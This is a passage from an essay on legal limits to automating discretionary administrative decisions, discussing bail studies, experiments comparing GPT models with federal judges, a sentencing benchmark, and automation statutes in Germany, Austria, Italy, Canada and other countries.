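Manchanda and colleagues measured consistency by comparing a case with two others that had similar recorded features, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. The same magistrate reached the same result about 76% of the time. Different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Some of this disagreement may reflect facts missing from the data, but missing facts should affect both comparisons, so they don't easily explain the gap. Models fitted to the decisions of two magistrates gave opposite answers in about 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. The defendant's race was among the 15 most predictive features for 12 of the 21 magistrates, which is concerning but does not prove that race influenced them.

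The study's title question is about whether simple rules can reproduce each magistrate's decisions. The researchers used small decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For each magistrate, they generated every tree that fitted almost as well as the best one and set aside the cases that none of those trees got right, about 18% of the total. They then fitted new trees to the remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

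That figure overstates how well the trees explain the decisions, because the researchers had already removed the cases that trees could not explain. Refusals were also so common in the full data that always refusing a personal bond would have matched 82.5% of decisions. The researchers partly account for this by reporting a measure that gives grants and refusals equal weight.

The cases they set aside are more relevant to weak discretion. The researchers read the records for a sample of 100 of these cases and traced every one to a mistake on a form, to events outside the county that the data did not include, or to details that the magistrate heard but nobody entered as data. In one pair, both defendants faced the same class of family assault charge, and the database recorded the two crimes alike. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and received a personal bond. The other had repeatedly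 punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate refused him one. A magistrate who distinguishes between those two men is doing what the standard requires. Manchanda and colleagues call such cases noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn a magistrate's usual pattern.

Weak discretion in this court therefore looks largely routine, though a minority of cases, including the overpaid claimant's, depend on facts that no form records. The study doesn't show whether the routine decisions were right, because a magistrate can apply a bad rule consistently. It also doesn't show that magistrates reason by simple rules, since a short formula can predict a decision that a magistrate weighed carefully.

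Findings like these support what Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the Better Decision Argument. Critics of automation say that programs are opaque, biased and disrespectful of dignity. Defenders reply that people can be these things too, so the objections establish a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox's main example is the American legal scholar Aziz Huq, who rejected a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and proposed instead "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. Huq also considers encoding a judgment beforehand a safeguard, because it commits the state to treating people by general criteria and makes it harder for an official to act on a whim. In the overpayment case, the claimant's rudeness on the telephone would at least not lead a program to recover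 the money.

The best-known evidence for this side also comes from bail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will flee. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with a trained model's predictions from the same information. They estimated that following the model could cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, while also reducing racial disparities. People who defend leaving these decisions to judges need to justify the additional jailing.

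Another American legal scholar, Cary Coglianese, argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that responsible use of machine learning could satisfy the existing principles of administrative law and might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does. He and David Lehr distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires the government to justify it. An agency can give that justification by explaining what it designed an algorithm to achieve and how it tested the results, even if nobody can trace each step of a calculation. Coglianese concedes that an automated state might be less empathetic, but warns against overstating the empathy of existing bureaucracies.

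All this is persuasive where the law requires a prediction. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 30% risk of missing court, about 30% do miss court, and the court can eventually check this in its records for the people it releases. A judgment that something is "unreasonable" can't be checked against an outcome in this way. The office could calibrate a model to past decisions by officials or tribunals, but the model would then predict what they would decide, including their inconsistencies and biases. Posner and Saran point out that few important disputes depend on a single measurable quantity the way bail decisions do under New York law. Where the law sets a standard, someone has to judge which decisions are better before anyone can show that a machine makes better ones.

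### Uncertainty about what is right

Cox argues that both sides have overlooked *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can persist even when someone knows every relevant fact. An official might know everything about the claimant's savings, calls and sister and still be unsure whether it would be unreasonable to ask for the money back.

According to Cox, a claimant wants an *aligned* explanation, in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the reasons that produced it. Cox argues that even an honest judge who responds rationally to normative uncertainty will often fail to provide one. This weakens the common argument for human decisions that people can explain themselves and opaque programs cannot.

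Suppose the official thinks there is a 60% chance that recovery would be reasonable. She also thinks that wrongly taking the money from a bereaved woman would be three times as bad as wrongly letting her keep it. She could handle the uncertainty by multiplying the badness of each mistake by its probability. The expected badness is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for recovery and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for waiver, so she waives the debt. She will write in her letter that recovery would be unreasonable, although she thinks this is probably false. She has hidden no bias or improper motive, but the letter doesn't describe how she reached the decision. Whether the statute allows her to reason this way is debatable. If it does, a demand for aligned explanations would count against her as well as against a program.

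The same uncertainty weakens the argument for better machine decisions, because "better" assumes that somebody knows what the program should aim at. Builders who don't know are often tempted to pick one objective and build it into the program. Cox says that this ignores the stakes and violates *dominance*, the principle that one should not choose an option when another is at least as good on every view one takes seriously and better on at least one.

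For example, suppose the office can recover the €2,400 at once or in instalments. If only the return of public money matters, the two may be equally good, but if hardship matters too, instalments are better. An official who was unsure which view was right would choose instalments, because demanding it all at once is better on neither view. A program whose only objective was to recover public money would have no basis for preferring instalments.

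Cox concludes that the debate should be about the *scope of choice*, meaning whether people should resolve their uncertainty once for a large group of cases or separately in each. For self-driving cars, Cox thinks a broad scope is probably right, because nobody has time to deliberate during a crash. A court's purpose, however, may be to confront hard cases one at a time. Cox does not claim to know the general answer, and warns that different scopes can produce conflicting results.

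For weak discretion, the legislature has often already settled the question, because words such as "in the circumstances" call for a separate decision in each case. But a narrow scope alone does not require a person. Cox's objection applies most clearly to programs built around one fixed objective, and Cox notes that engineers are already working on systems that would allow for uncertainty about their objectives and could report that they have no answer. The argument about explanation does not affect McCann's point about commitment, since an official can stand behind a decision that her letter explains badly.

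### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

The legal scholar Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran have tested whether language models decide cases as judges do. In the earlier of their two experiments, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal against a war crimes conviction, adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

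Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that pointed towards upholding the conviction, and others received one that pointed towards reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four resulting versions of the case.

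The judges upheld the unremorseful defendant's conviction about 35 percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o upheld convictions about 22 points less often when the precedent pointed towards reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The two diverged most when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that case, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did.

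Posner and Saran describe the model as *formalist*, meaning that it decides by the stated law alone. GPT-4o was more formalist than the judges, but it still upheld the conviction in roughly three-quarters of the runs in which the precedent favoured reversal. Those decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because the precedents were persuasive and not binding. Each judge had to decide how much weight to give them, which is itself an exercise of weak discretion. The experiment shows that a language model's decisions can depend on a factor the law treats as relevant and not on one it treats as irrelevant, and that experienced judges' decisions do not reliably do so. The irrelevance of remorse is open to some doubt, however, because Posner and Saran note that a judge might take it as evidence of what the defendant had intended.

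Their attempts to change the model's behaviour may matter more to a benefits office. When they told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, its opinions often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work and then dismissed it. The defendant's character still made no significant difference to the results. They also told it to decide the version of the case with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction under each of five legal philosophies, including one that allows judges to depart from formal law on moral or practical grounds. It upheld the conviction every time and gave a rationale to suit the philosophy.

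An office that told a model to "consider all the claimant's circumstances" might therefore get a thoughtful paragraph about the dying sister and the same demand the model would have written without the instruction. The paragraph alone is poor evidence that the circumstances affected the outcome, so the office would have to check whether they did. The judges' written reasons were no better a guide, since none of them mentioned sympathy either.

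Spamann and Klöhn had also run the experiment on 91 law students, who mostly followed the precedent, as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran infer that the model was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because few people think students judge better than judges. The inference is shaky, because students may lack experience and still be right not to let a defendant's manners affect his conviction. Posner and Saran themselves say there is no objective standard for deciding who did better. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training texts an idealised account in which judges simply apply the law, rather than what judges really do.

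The experiment also had a technical weakness. The trial judgments averaged about 229,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, but GPT-4o could take in only 128,000. The researchers had the model summarise the longest documents first, which may have removed subtle details about the defendant. They later repeated the experiment with other models, several of which could read the documents in full. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the results were still closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few models did favour the sympathetic defendant, so language models are not necessarily indifferent to personal circumstances.

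### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Posner and Saran's later experiment used a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one of those states, but both people lived in the other, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied.

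The method for choosing which state's law to apply depended on where the woman sued. Wyoming uses a rule that the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the state where both people lived as the correct choice under that standard. They also varied the state where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials and ran it 25 times on each version.

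| Law where the woman sued | Judges who chose the designated law | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. The headline comparison of GPT-5's 100% with the judges' 52% depends heavily on whether the South Dakota standard had one correct answer, because 48 of the 61 judges decided under that standard.

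Posner and Saran doubt that it did. The legal text behind the standard lists several connections for a court to consider, including where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. A comment adds that, for damages, the shared home state "would seem" likely to have the most significant relationship. That is guidance about the usual result, and the materials allowed judges to depart from it for various reasons. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the woman's medical treatment were all there, and thought the shared home "trivial" by comparison. That judge may have weighed the connections badly, but it is hard to say that the judge disobeyed the law.

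Discretion does not excuse all of the judges, though. Of the 26 who departed from the designated answer under the standard, 14 made errors in their opinions about the parties' home states, typically by using where they lived after the accident rather than where they lived when it happened, which is the legal test. A standard can contain fixed requirements like this, and someone who gets one wrong has made an ordinary mistake. In an opinion that Posner and Saran reproduce, GPT-5 applied the test correctly and explained why the driver's later move made no difference.

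The design also makes it hard to compare rules with standards, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard usually favours the shared home. A judge who simply believed that local law should govern accidents would look obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota, even if the form of the law had no effect on that judge. GPT-4.1, an older model, chose the designated law in every South Dakota run and in no Wyoming run. Posner and Saran suggest that it may just have favoured the shared home everywhere, which would produce the same results as following standards perfectly and failing to follow rules.

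Kansas's damages cap may also have influenced the judges. Only 31% of them applied Kansas law, although it was the designated answer for 46%. Some may have thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and used the flexibility of the standard to avoid that. Both judges who avoided Kansas law under the Wyoming rule cited a public policy exception. With so few judges, this explanation is plausible but not established. Posner and Saran's tests also give conflicting results on whether the gap between rule and standard is statistically significant.

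GPT-5's perfect score under the standard does not show whether it exercised weak discretion. The model may have compared the connections each time and rightly given the shared home more weight, or it may have treated the usual answer as a rule. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it included no version in which other connections should have outweighed the shared home. A program that mechanically applied "choose the shared home" in South Dakota would also have scored 100% there. The overpaid claimant needs a decision-maker that can recognise when the usual answer is wrong, which this experiment did not test.

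It also rewarded decision-makers for ignoring personal circumstances. Klerman and Spamann made a party sympathetic partly by saying that he or she cared for a sick aunt. This has no bearing on which state's law governs a car accident, so a good judge ignores it. Under the overpayment clause, however, caring for a sick relative is one of the things an official has to weigh. A model that ignores the aunt has correctly disregarded an irrelevant fact, but this does not show that it would give the sister proper weight.

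The finding also comes from 200 runs of one model rather than from 200 independent judges. If an office used that model for every claim, a misreading of the clause would probably affect every claimant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but older models scored between 50% and 92%, so the result doesn't apply to all language models. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6, which researchers have tested on real criminal cases.

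### Rigid and ungrounded decisions

Those tests come from *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tries to measure the balance between rules and circumstances. It contains 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images, written evidence and the relevant law. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One follows the court's actual decision, one applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and one argues from the story without proper legal support. Tu and colleagues draw on Dworkin's picture of discretion as an open space surrounded by a belt of restriction. They treat the last two judgments as different failures because the rigid one doesn't use the available discretion, while the ungrounded one exceeds its limits.

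A model reads the case without the outcome and produces a charge, a disposition (what the court does with the defendant), a sentence and its reasons. The researchers then calculate which of the three judgments its disposition and sentence are closest to. On the 128 evaluation cases, GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 94%. Of its eight misses, seven were nearer to the rigid judgment and one to the ungrounded judgment. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the court's judgment in 84%, with 15 of its 20 misses nearer to the rigid judgment. Smaller models with downloadable weights missed mostly toward the ungrounded judgment. Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the court's judgment in only 55% of cases, with two-thirds of its misses on the ungrounded side.

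The strongest models missed only a few cases, but the direction of their errors fits what Posner and Saran found and would matter to a benefits office. The overpayment clause makes recovery the default and waiver the exception, so a model that errs towards the statutory default will tend to err against claimants with unusual circumstances. Such claimants are few, so an office that tested only a model's overall accuracy could overlook this.

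JusticeAxis comes closer to weak discretion than the car accident does, because criminal sentencing requires courts to weigh personal circumstances. Language models' strong results on it make it hard to argue that they can only recite rules. But a sentence counts as correct if it matches what one court recorded, and another court might reasonably have imposed a different one. In Harris County, where magistrates agreed on similar cases little more than half the time, matching the record perfectly would partly mean predicting which magistrate sat that day. The score also compares only outcomes, so a model could reach the court's sentence without properly weighing the circumstances. Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names, but the recordings were public, so some of the cases may have been in the models' training data.

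Tu and colleagues built a system around Qwen3.8-27B that establishes each element of an offence before deciding the case. Its average score fell from 81% to 57% when they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, a result that concerns evidence more than judgment. The effect was more than twice that of removing any other part. A clerk's short note of the overpaid claimant's telephone calls could lose detail in the same way.

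## Laws that decide which decisions may be fully automated

A legislature can bar full automation of certain kinds of decision without waiting for researchers to agree on how well programs weigh circumstances. Before buying a program, a benefits office would then have to check whether the law allows its decisions to be fully automated, and a lawyer could often answer from the statute alone. How far such a law protects the overpaid claimant depends on its test. Germany's test is mainly whether a decision involves discretion, and Canada's is mainly how serious the consequences are, while Sweden's general permission depends on neither.

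### Germany's § 35a

In 2017 Germany added § 35a to its general Administrative Procedure Act, the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* or VwVfG. According to Lexmea's online copy of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, this section allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for repayment.

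The first element is authorisation by a legal provision for the particular field, so an office cannot authorise itself to automate by signing a contract with a software company. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a chapter of a comparative study of automated administration, explain that the section reserves the choice of suitable procedures for the legislature and also serves as a warning to choose carefully. The legislature has chosen few so far, and the main practical examples are notices for the broadcasting fee and the registration of motor vehicles.

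The second element excludes decisions that involve *Ermessen*, the choice of what to do once the statutory conditions are met. An office that "may" recover an overpayment has this choice, so § 35a bars it from fully automating the decision. The third element excludes decisions in which courts allow the authority a margin of assessment in judging whether a condition is met.

Two situations are borderline. In the first, the facts leave only one lawful choice, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. An automated decision may then be lawful, but unless the authority can describe the situation in advance, a program would have to exercise the judgment that § 35a excludes in order to identify it. In the second, the authority has bound its own discretion through internal guidelines, which a program could apply. This comes close to fettering that discretion if the guidelines leave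 no room for an unusual case.

A breach does not necessarily help the person affected. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars think an act issued without the required authorisation is unlawful but usually not void, so it stands unless someone challenges it. Courts may even disregard the error under a rule that excuses some procedural mistakes. If the program decided a matter that called for discretion, the defect also affects the substance of the decision and may make it void.

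§ 35a also does not cover decision support, so an office can avoid the test by having an official approve each demand. The provision does not specify how closely the official must review it.

### Why "unreasonable" can pass the test

Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and for social benefits, so a real benefits office there would not apply § 35a. Both codes allow full automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official. This example assumes, however, that the general Act governs the overpayment clause and that a legal provision authorises automated recovery.

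Because "unreasonable" is a condition, the clause gives the office no *Ermessen*, and everything depends on whether the word carries a margin of assessment.

On the more likely reading, the courts would decide the question afresh, so a program could issue the demand. On the other reading, the courts would accept the office's view within limits, and § 35a would forbid full automation. An official would do the same weighing on either reading, and the two differ only in how closely a court would check the result.

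| Version of the clause | *Ermessen* | Margin of assessment | Full automation, if authorised | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office must recover every overpayment above €50 | No | No | Allowed | No |
| The office must recover unless unreasonable, and courts review this in full | No | No | Allowed | Yes |
| The office must recover unless unreasonable, and courts review this only in part | No | Yes | Forbidden | Yes |
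| The office may recover | Yes | No | Forbidden | Yes |

The second row is the gap, because the decision takes weak discretion and § 35a still lets a program make it.

The second and third rows could sensibly be treated differently, because a court that decides the question afresh can fully correct a program's mistake, whereas if the court defers, the authority may be the last to judge the question. But a court can correct mistakes only for people who go to court. The claimant's letter never told her that recovery depended on reasonableness, and many people would rather pay €2,400 in instalments than sue over it.

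Passing the test would not make the office's €1,000 savings threshold lawful. § 35a settles only whether a program may issue the decision, which must still apply "unreasonable" correctly. A court could therefore overturn the demand for misapplying that term, but not because a program issued it. The Act also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider significant facts a person reports that the automatic process would miss. That duty should cover the two telephone calls, provided someone links them to the file.

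German scholars disagree about whether § 35a should exclude more decisions from full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite an argument by Martini and Nink that a phrase such as "prevailing public interest" can allow only one lawful result and still be too difficult for an algorithm to apply. On this view, § 35a should exclude decisions based on such phrases too. Guckelberger similarly holds that the section presupposes a simple measure. Ludwigs and Velling object that the legislative history does not support the broader exclusion, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that it does not.

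The argument from capability has also weakened since Martini and Nink wrote in 2018. German authorities still mainly use programs that follow fixed instructions, but the leading language models can now come close to courts' recorded sentences in most of the JusticeAxis cases. A bar on full automation that depends on what programs cannot do will cover fewer decisions as they improve. A lasting bar would need another basis, such as McCann's view that a person should stand behind each use of public power. Legislators could also draft the bar more directly, by making it depend on whether applying the provision takes case-by-case judgment. Finland's statute divides decisions between programs and officials in roughly this way.

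### German plans to reverse the default

Seven German states have copied § 35a into their own procedural laws, but Bavaria has not. Its Digital Act of 2022 has no condition about discretion or margins of assessment, so it doesn't rule out full automation just because a decision requires judgment. The Act does require authorities to check regularly that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and economical, and to offer advice and hearings by non-digital means.

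The federal government may move in the same direction. In Bund und Länder's *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2025), which the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed on 4 December, the federal government committed to reforming § 35a and other provisions by the end of 2027. Authorities currently need a legal provision before they can automate fully. Under the reform, they could use AI unless a statute forbids it.

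The agreement doesn't settle whether the conditions on discretion and margins of assessment would survive. If the reform reversed only the requirement of authorisation, the gap would become more serious. On the more likely reading, only the lack of authorisation under § 35a now stops an office from automating the overpayment clause. Without that requirement, the office could start at once unless parliament had anticipated the problem and prohibited it.

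Germany's federal and state governments also plan to restrict the internal objection that people in many fields must lodge before suing an authority. From the end of 2027, it would apply only where a statute expressly provides for it. Elsewhere, people who received a wrong automated decision might have to go straight to court. That weakens the argument that full court review makes it safe to automate decisions based on vague legal terms.

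There are serious reasons for reform. Authorities have hardly used full automation since 2017, and the governments want faster procedures that need considerably fewer staff. In the *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a progress report published in June, the federal government said it aimed to put a bill developing the VwVfG before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year. According to the report, the bill covers permits that count as granted when an authority misses its deadline, and other measures from the agenda. Academic lawyers have also discussed reform, for example in *Der zustimmungsbedürftige automatisierte Verwaltungsakt* (Marsch and Overkamp, 2025), which is about an automated administrative act that requires consent.

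### Sweden, Estonia and Austria

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, generally allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The provision does not distinguish rules from standards, so the benefits office would need no further authorisation under that Act to automate the overpayment clause. It would still have to investigate the case properly and give reasons, and the €1,000 program would probably not satisfy the duty to investigate.

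This approach relies on someone enforcing the general duties. In a 2024 report funded by the Nordic Council of Ministers, researchers from seven Nordic and Baltic countries noted that courts did little to oversee digital administration, and that ombudsmen seemed to be taking the lead in the Nordic countries. An ombudsman can examine a whole system, which suits this kind of failure better than a single lawsuit. But the investigation begins only after claimants have received their letters.

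*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) describes a different solution that Estonia considered. A draft amendment to the country's procedural law would have let expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules, make discretionary decisions. Internal guidelines would have specified the alternatives that the algorithm could consider. Critics thought the draft was too cautious because it excluded machine learning, but also that it overlooked decisions for which human judgment is essential.

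For the overpayment clause, such a guideline might list full recovery, recovery in instalments and waiver, and state when each applies. The guideline would be better than the threshold the programmer chose after talking to a caseworker, because an official with authority would have adopted it and a court could examine it. But it would still fix the answer before the claimant had said anything. Estonian practice is more restrained than the draft. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, which compares how several countries would handle two invented cases, reports that Estonian systems do not exercise discretionary powers even in their more important tasks.

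Austria has taken up the idea of guidelines and added controls on the software. Its procedural law currently requires a person to approve every written decision, including those a machine produces in large numbers. The federal chancellery's draft *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026) would let the highest authority in each field issue a regulation listing the matters suitable for full automation. Suitability would depend on the facts involved, the legal questions and the state of technology.

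In the notes accompanying the draft (*Erläuterungen*), the chancellery explains that neither discretion nor a vague statutory term would in itself rule out automation. It cites scholars who think an authority can automate discretion when it can decide in advance how to use it. For simply structured decisions, it also suggests that officials could define types of case beforehand and program the answers. Both suggestions suit recurring situations, but nobody anticipated the overpaid claimant's situation.

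The draft's other idea is that the authority must keep a "determining influence" over the decision. The phrase comes from a 1987 judgment in which Austria's Constitutional Court accepted computer-generated decisions. The court held that the constitution does not require a decision to be traceable to what a particular person thought, but that the authority must have real control over the process that produces it. The head of the authority can meet this requirement for a hand-written program by approving its use, because the program's rules fix every result in advance.

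The chancellery would require more of systems that learn from data. The authority would need enough information about the system and its training data to make an informed forecast of its results. Documented tests would have to show that the results rest only on what the law requires. The system could not normally keep changing itself, and adapting it to new case law would require new approval and new tests. The person affected could also refuse automation at the outset or object afterwards to obtain a human decision, without giving reasons.

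The test of legal conformity improves on the practice in the invented benefits office, where the report checked the program only against its own specification. Testers who compared results with the statute might have discovered that the program had no way to receive information about a telephone call. But they would need test cases with unusual facts, and a regulation listing "overpayment recovery" as suitable gives them no particular reason to write any. The draft excludes the administrative courts, so a human judge would still decide every appeal.

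### Spain, Italy and Canada

Article 41 of Spain's national law on the public sector, Law 40/2015, regulates automated administrative action but does not mention discretion, so Covilla infers that authorities may automate discretionary decisions. The government's non-binding Digital Rights Charter calls for statutory authorisation and specific safeguards before they do. Some Spanish scholars want to ban this completely, while others would allow particular uses. Conticelli reports that Catalonia and Andalusia have stricter laws, which confine full automation to decisions without discretionary power, such as applying a formula to fixed requirements. As with § 35a, an office could argue that a clause obliging it to recover or waive leaves it no discretion.

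Italy's conditions for automating decisions came mainly from its administrative courts. In 2019 the highest of them, the Council of State, decided cases about an algorithm that had assigned schoolteachers to posts, sometimes far from home and in ways their rankings did not seem to explain. In April the court welcomed automation for standardised work but required that the people affected and the judge be able to understand the algorithm. In December it accepted that algorithms could, in principle, also be used for decisions involving discretion.

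The December judgment set three conditions. People must be able to learn that an algorithm is involved and understand its logic, a human must be able to check, confirm or reject the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. Unlike § 35a, the second condition would cover the overpaid claimant, because it applies whether or not the decision counts as discretionary. It would help her only if the official who could reject the demand also had a reason to look at it. In 2025 Italy's parliament passed Law 132/2025, which allows public administrations to use AI to support decisions but leaves the decision, and sole responsibility for it, with a person.

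Conticelli notes that Italian courts consider the efficiency of algorithms consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration. This is a reason to let an office automate the calculation of €2,400, but it does not show that asking for the money back is reasonable.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal policy issued in 2019 and since revised, bases the required human role on a system's potential impact. Departments must complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four levels. The levels reflect how seriously decisions could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and how easily the effects could be reversed. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

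This avoids arguments about whether a word confers discretion, and it directs officials' time to the cases where mistakes do the most harm. But a decision's impact does not determine how much judgment it requires. Recovery of €2,400 might well rank at one of the lower levels, since the office can refund the money if an appeal succeeds, and then no official would have to weigh the sister's illness. A decision that ends someone's only income might rank much higher even if it depended only on a date of birth. The directive is also only a policy, so it cannot excuse a federal department from the ordinary law against fettering, which McCann applies to automated and manual decisions alike.

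### Is a ban on automating discretion too broad?

Covilla objects that laws like § 35a prevent useful automation. German law already accepts some decisions that no official makes, such as a permit that counts as granted when the deadline passes. Covilla also argues that discretion often consists of finding correlations and making predictions, which machine learning does well. A city might use a model to decide which fruit sellers to inspect, or a transport authority might use one to assign staff according to demand and working hours. Covilla proposes that the law allow AI in such discretionary decisions, under conditions suited to their effect on people.

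The conditions adapt three existing duties. Under the duty of care, the authority must base its decision on sufficient and relevant information, and in some cases must hear the person affected. It must also give reasons that let the person understand why it chose one available option over another, and challenge that choice. A court must be able to review the decision, including how the authority developed and used the algorithm, but should intervene only if it finds a manifest error.

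Part of the objection is mistaken, because many of the attractive examples are already lawful in Germany. § 35a applies to administrative acts, and an authority that picks which shops to visit has usually not yet issued one. The section also does not stop a model from analysing complicated facts for an official who then decides.

Another of Covilla's examples shows a limit of prediction. A hypothetical local law requires the health authority to oversee fruit sellers and, if it finds rotten fruit, to close the shop, impose a fine or publish the offence in the newspaper. A model can predict where inspectors will find rotten fruit, and they can check the prediction by going there. Past data may also show which penalty best prevents a second offence, but someone still has to decide whether closing the shop is too harsh for a seller who had one bad crate.

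In the overpayment case, a model could likewise estimate whether the claimant can repay within a year, which is relevant to reasonableness but does not settle it. A law that followed the proposal would therefore have to separate the predictive part of a decision from the rest, but an office under pressure to save money has an incentive to describe the whole decision as a prediction.

The manifest error standard is also hard to defend for fully automated decisions. Covilla acknowledges that courts defer to officials partly because of their knowledge and experience. If a program replaces the official, a court should want evidence that the program deserves the same deference, because the authority no longer uses the expertise that partly justified it.

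A ban on automating discretion can also be too narrow. In one of Conticelli's invented cases, adapted from real events in the Netherlands, a restaurant owner uses an online platform to apply for financial help during the pandemic. The criteria appear to leave little or no discretion. The platform rejects her as ineligible without explaining why, and does not let her correct the form or apply again. She may have lost the money because of a clerical mistake. § 35a could allow this decision if a provision authorised it, and the owner would need other protections, such as a hearing and reasons.

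Still, an office can check whether it is breaking a ban before it harms anyone. Under the more flexible proposals, which impose duties to take care and give reasons, compliance depends on how well the office runs a system it has already paid for. This favours keeping a ban for decisions that require case-by-case judgment about a person, provided that the ban covers vague conditions as well as *Ermessen*. Inspection plans and staff rosters do not need the same protection.

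### Rewriting standards as rules

A strict ban on fully automating decisions that depend on a standard can tempt a legislature that wants automation to remove the standard. Parliament could replace "unless recovery would be unreasonable" with "unless the office caused the error and savings are below €1,000". § 35a would then allow full automation under any interpretation, and the claimant with €1,150 would have no legal argument left. She was better off when the program applied the same threshold unlawfully, because she could have asked a court to apply the statute.

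Parliament has the authority that the office lacked, so this would not be fettering, and the added certainty might even make it a good choice. But legislators may choose the rule because it suits the software and present the change as simplification, without any debate about which claimants would lose out.

Governments now encourage laws that computers can apply. In 2018 Denmark's political parties agreed that new legislation should be ready for digital administration, with simple rules and objective criteria where appropriate. Germany's federal and state governments want simpler, modular definitions. They plan to develop their existing check on whether draft laws are suitable for digital use, and to try out "Law as Code", which they hope will help to automate administration. None of this requires removing open-ended standards, and coding a draft law can expose an ambiguity before it harms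 anyone. But a drafter who has to show that a bill is ready for computers will find a threshold such as "below €1,000" easier to defend than a standard such as "unreasonable".

The German agenda would extend an approach from nature protection to other planning decisions. Federal law already assumes that, beyond a certain distance from a nest, a project does not significantly increase the risk of killing or injuring the animals that breed there. To speed up planning, the governments want to replace many individual assessments with standard presumptions like this one. A distance is easier for everyone to apply than a judgment about what is significant. A program can also measure a distance, so a reform like this can make automation possible without mentioning it.

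Relaxing the ban would reduce this pressure, since legislators could keep the standard and still have a program apply it. The statute would still say "in the circumstances", but the program would ignore most of them. Legislators choosing between the standard and a fixed rule might ask whether they would want the rule even if officials continued to make every decision. If not, they would be adopting it only to accommodate the software.

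Lawmakers can also write a fixed rule for some cases and leave the rest to discretion. A statute could waive every debt below €50, and every debt the office caused if the claimant has less than €1,000 in savings, and keep the test "unless recovery would be unreasonable" for all other debts. A program could issue the waivers on its own. The claimant with €1,150 would not qualify for either waiver, so the office would still have to consider what she did when she noticed the mistake and where the money went.

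## Dividing one decision between a program and an official

A statute that waives small debts by rule and leaves the rest to judgment assigns each case entirely to a program or to an official. An office can also split a single case. A program calculates the €2,400 and writes the letter, and an official decides whether to ask for the money. General legislation in Finland has permitted this since May 2023.

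### Finland's rules on automated decisions

Finnish agencies automated decisions for years before any statute clearly allowed it. In 2018 and 2019, parliament's constitutional committee objected to four bills that would have authorised automated decisions in particular fields, because the bills did not define precisely enough which decisions a program could make. In November 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found the tax administration's automated procedure unlawful. According to a Finnish parliamentary committee report, the country's legal overseers also thought the procedures at Kela, the national social insurance institution, lacked a proper legal basis.

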